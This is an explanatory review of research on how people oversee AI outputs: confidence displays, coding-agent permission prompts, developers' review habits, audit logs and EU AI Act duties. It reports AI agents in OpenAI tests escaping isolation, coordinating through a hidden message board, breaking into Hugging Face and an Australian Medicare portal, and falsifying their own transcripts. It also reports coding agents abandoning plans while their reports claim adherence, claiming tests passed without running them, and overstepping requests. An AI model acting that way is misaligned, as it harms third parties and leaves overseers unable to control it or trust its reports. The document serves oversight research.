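Colouring figures by generation probability worked better in a shopping task. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people online to use a chatbot to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some participants saw figures in red when the model had given those figures a probability of 50 per cent or less, and some of this group also saw the other figures in green. The researchers set the chatbot up to be reliable in the first two comparisons and often wrong on the first query of the third.

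On that third comparison, 26 per cent of people chose the right car without colours, 53 per cent with red alone, and 58 per cent with red and green. The gain came mostly from people who saw red and asked again. Spatharioti and colleagues examined participants who had asked for the whole comparison in one query. Without colours, 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so in the second comparison, where the answer was usually right and unflagged, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. The red flags therefore increased checking, although about half of these people still didn't follow up. There was no sign that people checked unflagged answers less than they would have without colours.

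The test favoured the colours in one respect, because people checked by asking the same chatbot again, and the researchers had supplied it with the correct measurements for every query after the wrong one. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

A chatbot's uncertainty can also appear in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people online eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw chatbot answers with links to sources, and half of those answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers also began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

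People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the chatbot less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8 per cent compared with 80.9) and were right more often (72.8 per cent compared with 63.9). That gain partly reflects how bad the chatbot was, because people without a chatbot were right 74.2 per cent of the time.

The evidence on checking is less clear. In the group with first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1 per cent of hedged answers and 23.0 per cent of unhedged ones. The group that never saw a hedge reported searching for 19.1 per cent, so hedging some answers doesn't seem to have made people check the rest less. But these figures are self-reports, and logged clicks on the chatbot's links didn't rise with hedging. Participants claimed to have used the links for about two thirds of the questions but clicked one for only roughly a third, though some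 may have read just the titles.

Many studies of worded confidence measure whether people accept an answer, but not whether they check it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), for example, people relied on 4 per cent of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 per cent of those introduced with "I am certain it's".

### When a score replaces outside checks

A detailed display of uncertainty may reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and logged their link clicks and web searches. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw uncertain words shaded red, and one saw the argument as a diagram with a score for each reasoning step.

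People who saw the diagram clicked links for 31.8 per cent of questions and searched the web for 24.7 per cent, compared with 55.7 and 34.2 per cent for people who saw no scores. The single score and the shaded words produced no detectable drop in clicks or searches, though people who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often. Accuracy was similar in all four groups.

In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, the step-by-step scores seem to have reduced searches mostly for answers that were right. People with the diagram ran searches on 15.7 per cent of the right answers and 33.9 per cent of the wrong ones, while people who saw no scores ran searches on about a third of all answers. These figures are less alarming than the researchers' concern that the scores steer people away from independent fact-checking. Link clicks fell more steeply, though, and probably for wrong answers too.

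The drop may have come from the diagram's layout rather than the scores. The diagram rearranged the answer into a claim with arguments for and against it, which may have looked so complete that people felt no need to look elsewhere. One participant gave roughly that reason for not verifying. No group saw the diagram without scores, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### The confident error

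The main objection to checking low-scoring outputs first is that overseers will reach the most dangerous outputs, wrong answers with high scores, last or never. The problem gets worse when a score covers only one kind of error. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that an object detector can assign high confidence to the label "cyclist" and still draw the box in the wrong place. Ordinary annotation tools show only the confidence in the label, and an annotator could easily assume it applies to the box as well.

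Vasconcelos and colleagues found a possible case of this. In one draft, the edit-based highlighting marked a single unwanted zero. Deleting it made the code pass every test provided, but the code still failed on one unusual input the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with that highlight submitted the flawed version, compared with two of the eleven without any highlights. These numbers are far too small to show that the highlight caused the oversight.

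Even without a confidence score, an overseer usually can't check every output. If she could, the objection would be decisive. The annotators with plain boxes show how badly people can choose what to check on their own. If a score is calibrated and varies between outputs, the high-scoring outputs contain fewer errors, so an hour spent checking the low-scoring ones will usually catch more of them. The overseer will miss some confident errors, but probably fewer errors overall.

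This reply holds only when the scores are reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. An overseer can't discover this by checking only low-scoring outputs, so she also needs to check some high-scoring ones at random. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. A drug dose with a score of 98 per cent may deserve a check before a spelling correction with a score of 70 per cent.

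People can keep checking outputs that a system has cleared, at least when they understand the consequences of a miss. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students blurry images for one second each, along with a system's verdict on whether a target was present. The students could give up two points to look again, and gained or lost ten points depending on their answer. They looked again more often after "no target" than after "target", even when both verdicts were equally reliable. Describing the task as cancer screening instead of tissue sorting made them check cleared images more often. But at least one in five of the "no target" verdicts was wrong, so the students had good reason to doubt them. An overseer has much less reason to look again if only one in a thousand cleared cases is wrong.

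## Do people read what an AI agent shows them before they approve it?

Someone who supervises a coding agent has more to look at than a score or an explanation. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website. The agent may start by showing her a plain-language plan that lists the files it will change, then wait for her to accept it. While it works, prompts ask her to approve the commands it is about to run, and the trace scrolls past. At the end she receives the changed code, often as a *diff*, which marks each line added or removed, along with the agent's summary of its work.

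Developers seem to read plans and finished code much more than prompts and traces. The evidence is best for prompts, because Anthropic has published both usage figures and a test with planted commands. The evidence for plans, code and traces comes mostly from developers' own accounts of what they do.

### Approval rates for prompts and plans

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97 per cent. The company describes neither sample, so the change may only reflect differences in what it counted. If both figures cover the same kinds of user and prompt, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months.

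Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They wouldn't reject so many if they all clicked "approve" out of habit, so many users must at least glance through the plan. But the gap between 39 and 3 per cent probably exaggerates the difference in attention. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, and a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans are also written in ordinary language, which is easier to follow than a long shell command.

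Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an *allow-rule*, a setting that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules cover every script in a programming language such as Python, and an agent that can run any Python script can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Approval rates exclude all this activity, so they don't measure how much of an agent's work a person looks at. Rules written in advance are also not enough by themselves to keep an agent within the user's request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that of 148 actions that went beyond the request and ran under such rules, a person had approved 133 when asked.

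### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic planted commands that plainly deserved refusal. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically checks each command before it runs, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

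The testers weren't clicking entirely at random. Ordinary users refuse about 3 per cent of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, they were roughly four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts.

About 17 per cent of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in a session. After 50 or more prompts, only about 5 per cent did, which is slightly above the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been approving quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when to show each command. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved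 the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work.

Some testers may have read the command but approved it anyway because they had no code of their own to lose and thought it would do no serious harm in a test environment. The experiment's results would count them as having missed the danger, so the share of testers who read the prompt may be higher than 13.6 per cent.

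The planted commands were also easier for the classifier to recognise, because they were dangerous whatever the user had asked for. Real mistakes often look more reasonable. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). She may mean only those on her own machine, but the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The command looks alarming only to someone who knows what she meant. The user knows, but the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17 per cent, mostly because it treated something the user had said as permission.

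A person who reads the prompts may therefore add more protection in real work than one would expect from six commands out of 1,053. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a mistake like the one with the branches takes closer reading to notice than a plainly dangerous command, and most testers approved even the plainly dangerous commands.

Weaker evidence from real projects supports the experiment's result. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions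 may also have run under an allow-rule, in which case nobody saw a prompt.

### What developers say they read

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they had found. The table gives some of the survey answers. Some questions allowed more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share | People asked |
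|---|---|---|
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% | 107 |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% | 107 |
| They skim requests | 33.6% | 107 |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% | 107 |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% | 107 |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% | 107 |
| They sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning | 42.1% | 107 |
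| They let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% | 107 |
| They review the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% | 115 |
| They check the reasoning trace or logs | 67.0% | 115 |

The answers aren't very consistent. About 75 people said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 must mean something other than careful reading by close attention. Some may look only for a particular file name or command, which can be a sensible way to use limited time. Others may overestimate how careful they are. Similarly, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood what their agent was doing and 62.6 per cent said they sometimes doubted that agents did what they claimed, so at least a third of respondents said both.

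The sample probably makes developers look more attentive than they are. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and people who care about permissions are more likely to answer a survey about them. Eight respondents said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the survey ended there for them. Some may use settings that produce no prompts, but the group could also include the least attentive people in the sample.

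The interviews suggest why attention declines. One developer worried about permission requests at first but "stopped caring" as similar ones kept appearing. Another found it exhausting to read and decide on each request. A third said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof of what a user wants, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Systems that learn from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore keep allowing actions that a developer approved only because they were tired.

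In the survey, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention, while 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The difference isn't enough to show self-deception, because the figures come from different people and the survey covered a general habit, while the test recorded a single moment. Also, 82.2 per cent of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is roughly what the testers had. Both figures could be accurate if developers are careful with an employer's database and careless in somebody else's test environment.

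Even so, the gap is probably real. Most respondents said they take extra care over risky requests, and the planted commands were highly risky. To measure the gap, researchers would have to survey developers and later plant a dangerous command in the same developers' ordinary work.

### Comparing reviewers' words with their gaze

One experiment did compare what the same people said and did, though they were reviewing finished code rather than permission prompts. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictitious AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how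 people looked at the same code with and without it.

The label made people look at the code for longer. It added about 15 seconds (60 per cent) on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) on a six-line passage, but made no meaningful difference on the shortest passages. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. To test this, Khojah and colleagues measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, because people who read line by line make shorter jumps than people who skim. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, so the researchers concluded that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

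This conclusion is open to doubt. A person who reads a passage carefully twice makes eye jumps of the same length as one who reads it carefully once, but most people would call the double reading more thorough. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which looking longer at faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. Khojah and colleagues put faults into all four files but did not record how many each participant found, so their data can't show whether the extra seconds helped.

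Some participants also looked more than they realised. Twenty of the 32 said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code by the same standards, but even they tended to take a quick extra look at the labelled passages or the prompt. The prompt may account for some of the added time, because 14 participants used it to check whether the code did what someone had asked for or to understand its purpose. A label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

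Participants in the experiment had up to ten minutes per file and nothing else to do. A developer with five agents running and a release due that afternoon may see the same label and spend no longer than usual on the file, or not open it.

### Watching an agent at work

Developers rarely read a coding agent's reasoning trace as it appears, at least according to interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). All 17 used coding agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning, and when they did look, they skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as the agent taking unusually long.

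These developers may have had good reason not to watch the agent closely. They split their work into small tasks, so the agent often finished quickly and they could check the result. Small tasks also limit the damage an unwatched agent can do. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that people who hand over longer and more complex jobs may need to watch more closely. Their interviews are over a year old, and agents can now work unattended for much longer.

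In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0 per cent of respondents said they check the trace or logs. This seems to conflict with the interviews, but someone who never watches an agent work and only opens a log after a failure could truthfully give that answer. The survey didn't measure how often people check the logs or how much of them they read.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), a small observational study, describes how engineers' attention fell while they used the coding agent Cline. Four engineers at a software company in the Philippines each used it to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. Three read the agent's plan closely and one skimmed it. Once the agent began to work, two of the engineers looked away from the laptop until it produced a result or asked a question. Afterwards, none of the four could correctly say how many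 functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

The study had four participants, so it can show only that this happens, not how often. Counting functions is also a poor test of oversight, because a careful reviewer has no reason to remember the number. The paper's title comes from one engineer's remark about the agent's output. The same engineer noticed inconsistencies in the resulting spreadsheet and kept instructing the agent until it had fixed them. The engineer could check the work without reading the text by comparing the spreadsheet directly with what they wanted. That check would miss an action that didn't change the spreadsheet, such as deleting an unrelated file.

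Changing how people supervise an agent may not make them better at correcting it. Chen and colleagues compared oversight strategies for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through the screen. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

Many chatbots also display their "thinking" before an answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied people who asked a chatbot for help with personal problems. A panel with the chatbot's thinking appeared automatically for five seconds, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have chosen to open it.

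Participants saw the chatbot as warmer when its displayed thinking stressed emotional support and as more competent when it stressed expertise. Those who saw no thinking found the chatbot less engaging. One sample text had 44 words, about twice as many as most people read in five seconds, so participants may have formed an impression from text they hadn't finished reading. Emotional support is very different from approving a shell command, but a reasoning panel might reassure a developer in much the same way.

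### What developers check instead

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. How closely they read depended on what the code was for. One developer, who works on parts of larger systems, reads and approves every line because colleagues may ask in a meeting what any of it does. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only need to work in a demonstration.

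Reading every line is slow, and asking the agent to fix one problem can mean reading everything again, since the agent may have changed other lines. Many of the developers therefore checked something easier, often the plan, and treated it as evidence about the code. If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it and the result was probably sound. This may help explain why people reject so many plans, since a developer who expects to skim the code later has good reason to argue about the plan first.

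Coding agents don't always follow the plans they state. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a record of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the planned steps. When an agent departed further from its plan, the sequence of steps in its final report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. A developer who approves a plan and then reads only the final report could find that the two agree, even though the agent did something else.

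The final report also left out most of what the agent did, referring to about one action in eleven on average. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, because nobody wants to read about every file the agent opened. Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained no sign that it had run any.

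Passing tests are the other main substitute for reading code. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated a passing test as proof that the code worked, and one asks the agent to run the tests and show the results. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues that gives some support for this preference. Reviewers in that study shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed that a machine had written the change. Tests are a good substitute when someone has checked what they cover and has seen them run. They are much weaker if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests and the developer has read neither.

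These shortcuts may do less harm than one would expect from the figures. In the recorded sessions, developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had departed from its plan. Many departures were probably harmless, and some may have been improvements, since an agent can find information in the code that it didn't have when it wrote the plan. But developers correct only the problems they notice, so those who trust the plan may leave a bad departure in place.

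Reading every line doesn't guarantee a useful check either. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer admitted to being no judge of Go, then said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". That review would probably have counted as thorough if measured by clicks, time or gaze.

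## Who reads audit logs, and when?

A developer sees an agent's trace and permission prompts while the agent works, but an audit log stays in storage until someone decides to open it. A coding agent's log is usually the saved trace and the user's instructions. In a loan-scoring system, an entry might contain the applicant's data, the score, the model version and the name of the officer who made the decision.

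Users have to respond to a permission prompt, even if only with a careless click, but nobody has to read an audit log. Logs are also long and mostly routine, and by the time someone reads one the action is over, so the reader can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat. People therefore tend to open logs in response to something specific, such as a complaint, a breakdown or an alert. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9 per cent of developers wanted audit logs, but some of them may not have planned to read them.

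A log can be valuable even if nobody reads it routinely. Crash investigators need an aircraft's flight recorder whether or not anyone looked at its data before the crash. This defence is weaker when harm continues for weeks, because someone reading the log earlier could have stopped it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. These duties fall on both the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, is a deployer.

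Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

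None of these articles explicitly requires anyone to read the logs, or specifies how many to read or how often. A company that stores its logs for six months meets the storage duty even if it never opens them. Another article requires providers to analyse data on the system's performance after sale, which would be hard to do without ever opening a log. Deployers also have to monitor the system, but unless the provider's instructions call for log review, they could probably rely on error rates, complaints and summary charts.

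Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the awareness duty falls only on providers, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and depends partly on how the deployer organises their work. A provider can't control, for example, how many applications a loan officer must review.

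Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. A record of whether the overseer opened the evidence before deciding would help, but the Act doesn't require one for most systems.

The duties for high-risk AI have not started yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties would probably not have covered the two incidents described next, because they happened while OpenAI was training and testing its own models.

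### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was able to date many of the agents' actions to the minute in an August technical report because its systems had recorded them, sometimes months before anyone understood their importance.

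On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the server became an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents and their message board but decided the test could continue.

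The evening before that alert, agents had gained administrator access to the server. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had made the server unavailable. It revoked their credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face says it cut off their access on 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

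OpenAI finally investigated its agents after an alert on 19 July about their activity inside OpenAI's own systems. It began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised the credentials, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

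Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the events of May and June as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Unread records can't explain all of this, because people saw the message board in May and again in June. They either didn't consider it dangerous or didn't pass the information to people who could have connected it with later events. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

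### The Medicare portal

A second incident went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

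OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to go back through its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it found the incident during that review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, so it may find more incidents.

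After the discovery, OpenAI waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

The Australian government had not detected the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI for the delay in telling his government.

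The table shows how long it took OpenAI to notice each action.

| What agents did | Started | OpenAI noticed | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes for one another on an internal server | 12 May | Around 26 May | About 2 weeks | An internal team saw an agent doing it |
| Gained administrator access to the server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | The server became unavailable |
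| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| Broke into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | A review of old records after the Hugging Face attack |

These delays may understate how long unwanted actions usually go unnoticed, because they cover only incidents that OpenAI eventually found and leave out any still undetected.

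### Unread logs in hospitals and security

For decades, hospitals have logged who opens which patient's record. American law goes further than the AI Act here, because the federal security rule for health data explicitly requires hospitals to regularly review records such as audit logs.

Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a case with the US Department of Health and Human Services. Someone had used a former employee's login at an affiliated doctor's practice to open patient records every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. According to the department, Memorial had failed to review its records of system activity regularly, even though its own risk analyses had identified the problem.

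In 2019, the Dutch data protection authority fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 after dozens of staff had looked at a well-known patient's file without a good reason. The hospital logged who opened each file but didn't check the log often enough, and its login security was also too weak. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

Regulators usually investigate a hospital after something has gone wrong, so we can't infer from these cases how many hospitals neglect their logs. But Memorial's case shows that even an explicit duty to review logs doesn't guarantee that anyone will review them.

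Breach investigators have found the same neglect outside medicine. In its *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company Verizon found that 86 per cent of victims had evidence of the breach in their logs, yet outside parties discovered 61 per cent of breaches. The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how many breaches routine reading would have caught. Verizon's investigators knew a breach had happened and roughly what to look for, whereas an employee reading the same log earlier would have had to notice a few suspicious lines among millions.

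### Software that reads the log first

People can't read the logs of large agent systems unaided. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person working full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them.

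METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. It warns that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and that people found their work hard to spot-check because both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were difficult to interpret. The investigators themselves thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

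Some of the records were also false, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR's automated search found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The falsifications METR saw were small tests, but it can't rule out that it missed more serious ones. An agent with enough access to a company's systems might be able to rewrite the log of its own actions, which a hospital employee who snoops in a patient's file usually can't do.

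Hugging Face also needed software to interpret its evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs and used AI models to decipher material the agents had encrypted.

OpenAI now uses software to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and to alert staff to anything suspicious. It aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting a problem. Before the attack, it had used such monitoring mainly on internal coding agents. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what the attack looked like. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it act, and the staff who received the 27 June alert let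 the test continue.

The American retailer Target had a similar failure in 2013, when thieves stole about 40 million customers' card numbers. A US Senate committee's staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), found that the company had apparently failed to respond to several automatic warnings from its security software. The software had flagged the right events, but no one stopped the theft in time.

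Few studies have measured how closely people read the log entries that software selects. The best evidence comes from security analysts' own accounts. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts who review security alarms for a living. The analysts described large numbers of false alarms, many of them set off by real but unusual events that had a legitimate explanation. An analyst who has seen hundreds of these has some reason to expect the next alarm to be harmless.

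To address this, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June, the staff on call would have needed proof that the agents' activity was harmless before letting the test continue.

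## What does weighing costs against benefits predict?

Clinicians who close an alert in three seconds and developers who approve a command without reading it have other uses for their time. One way to explain their behaviour is to ask whether checking would have been worth it to them. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how good the check is, how much an error would hurt the overseer and how long the check takes. An employer or designer can change all four, so the approach is useful even if overseers never make this calculation.

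### The value of a check

Write *p* for the chance that an output is wrong, *d* for the chance that checking reveals an error if there is one, *L* for the loss the overseer would bear from an error that gets through, and *c* for the verification cost. An overseer who accepts an output unchecked can expect to lose *p* × *L*. If she checks it, she pays *c* for certain and still misses some errors, so she can expect to lose *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

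*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a loan officer uses an AI system that reads applicants' incomes from their bank statements and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Each error she misses adds an hour of work later, when she has to reopen the file. Comparing the figure with the statement takes two minutes and reveals half of the errors. The check therefore saves her 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes on average but takes two minutes, so she will skip it if she cares only about her own time.

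The break-even error rate is *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), or 2 minutes ÷ 30 minutes, which is 6.7 per cent. If a designer links each figure to the right line of the statement and cuts the check to 30 seconds, the break-even rate falls to 1.7 per cent. The supervisor should then check every file, even though she is no more conscientious than before.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for people who review data that software has extracted from documents. It replaces *d* with the chance that an entry is wrong after review, which accounts for mistakes that reviewers introduce. If 3 per cent of entries are wrong after review, reviewing a system that gets 2 per cent wrong raises the error rate, so it does harm even if the review is free.

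### Scores and surprises

The loan officer can check some files and skip others. Suppose a confidence score marks 10 per cent of the files as doubtful, and 11 per cent of the marked files contain an error, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2 per cent. Checking a marked file is now worth 0.11 × 0.5 × 60 = 3.3 minutes, more than the two minutes it takes, while checking an unmarked one is worth only 0.3. If she checks only the marked files, she does a tenth of the reading and catches 27.5 per cent of all errors, compared with 50 per cent if she checked every file.

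Surprise can work like a score. Suppose half of the wrong incomes look odd to her, but only 5 per cent of the right ones do. The chance that a figure is wrong then rises from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent if it looks odd, well above break-even, and falls to about 1 per cent if it looks normal. She therefore has good reason to look harder when she disagrees with the system, as the physicians and dermatologists did, and little reason to check a figure when she would have made the same error herself.

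### When someone else bears the loss

So far *L* has included only the hour the loan officer would lose to an error. Suppose the applicant and other staff would lose another nine hours between them, making ten in total. The table shows the results for 1,000 files containing 20 errors.

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Errors caught | Net gain to her, in minutes | Net gain to everyone, in minutes |
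|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked files | 200 | 5.5 | 130 | 3,100 |
| All files | 2,000 | 10 | −1,400 | 4,000 |

Checking only the marked files is best for her, although the total benefit to everyone would be greatest if she checked them all. Checking the 900 unmarked files would take her 1,800 minutes and save 2,700 minutes in total, but only 270 of those would be her own. Minutes are a crude measure of the harm a wrongly refused mortgage does to a family, but a larger harm to the applicant would only widen the gap between what is best for her and what is best overall.

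Her decision depends on the loss she expects to feel. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about developers who skim a long diff. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes the rational choice even for someone who intends to be careful. Targets can make shallow review more likely. According to research summarised in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), people with many duties shift their effort towards the ones on which they are evaluated. A loan officer whose manager counts closed files therefore has a reason to put closing files ahead of reviewing them carefully.

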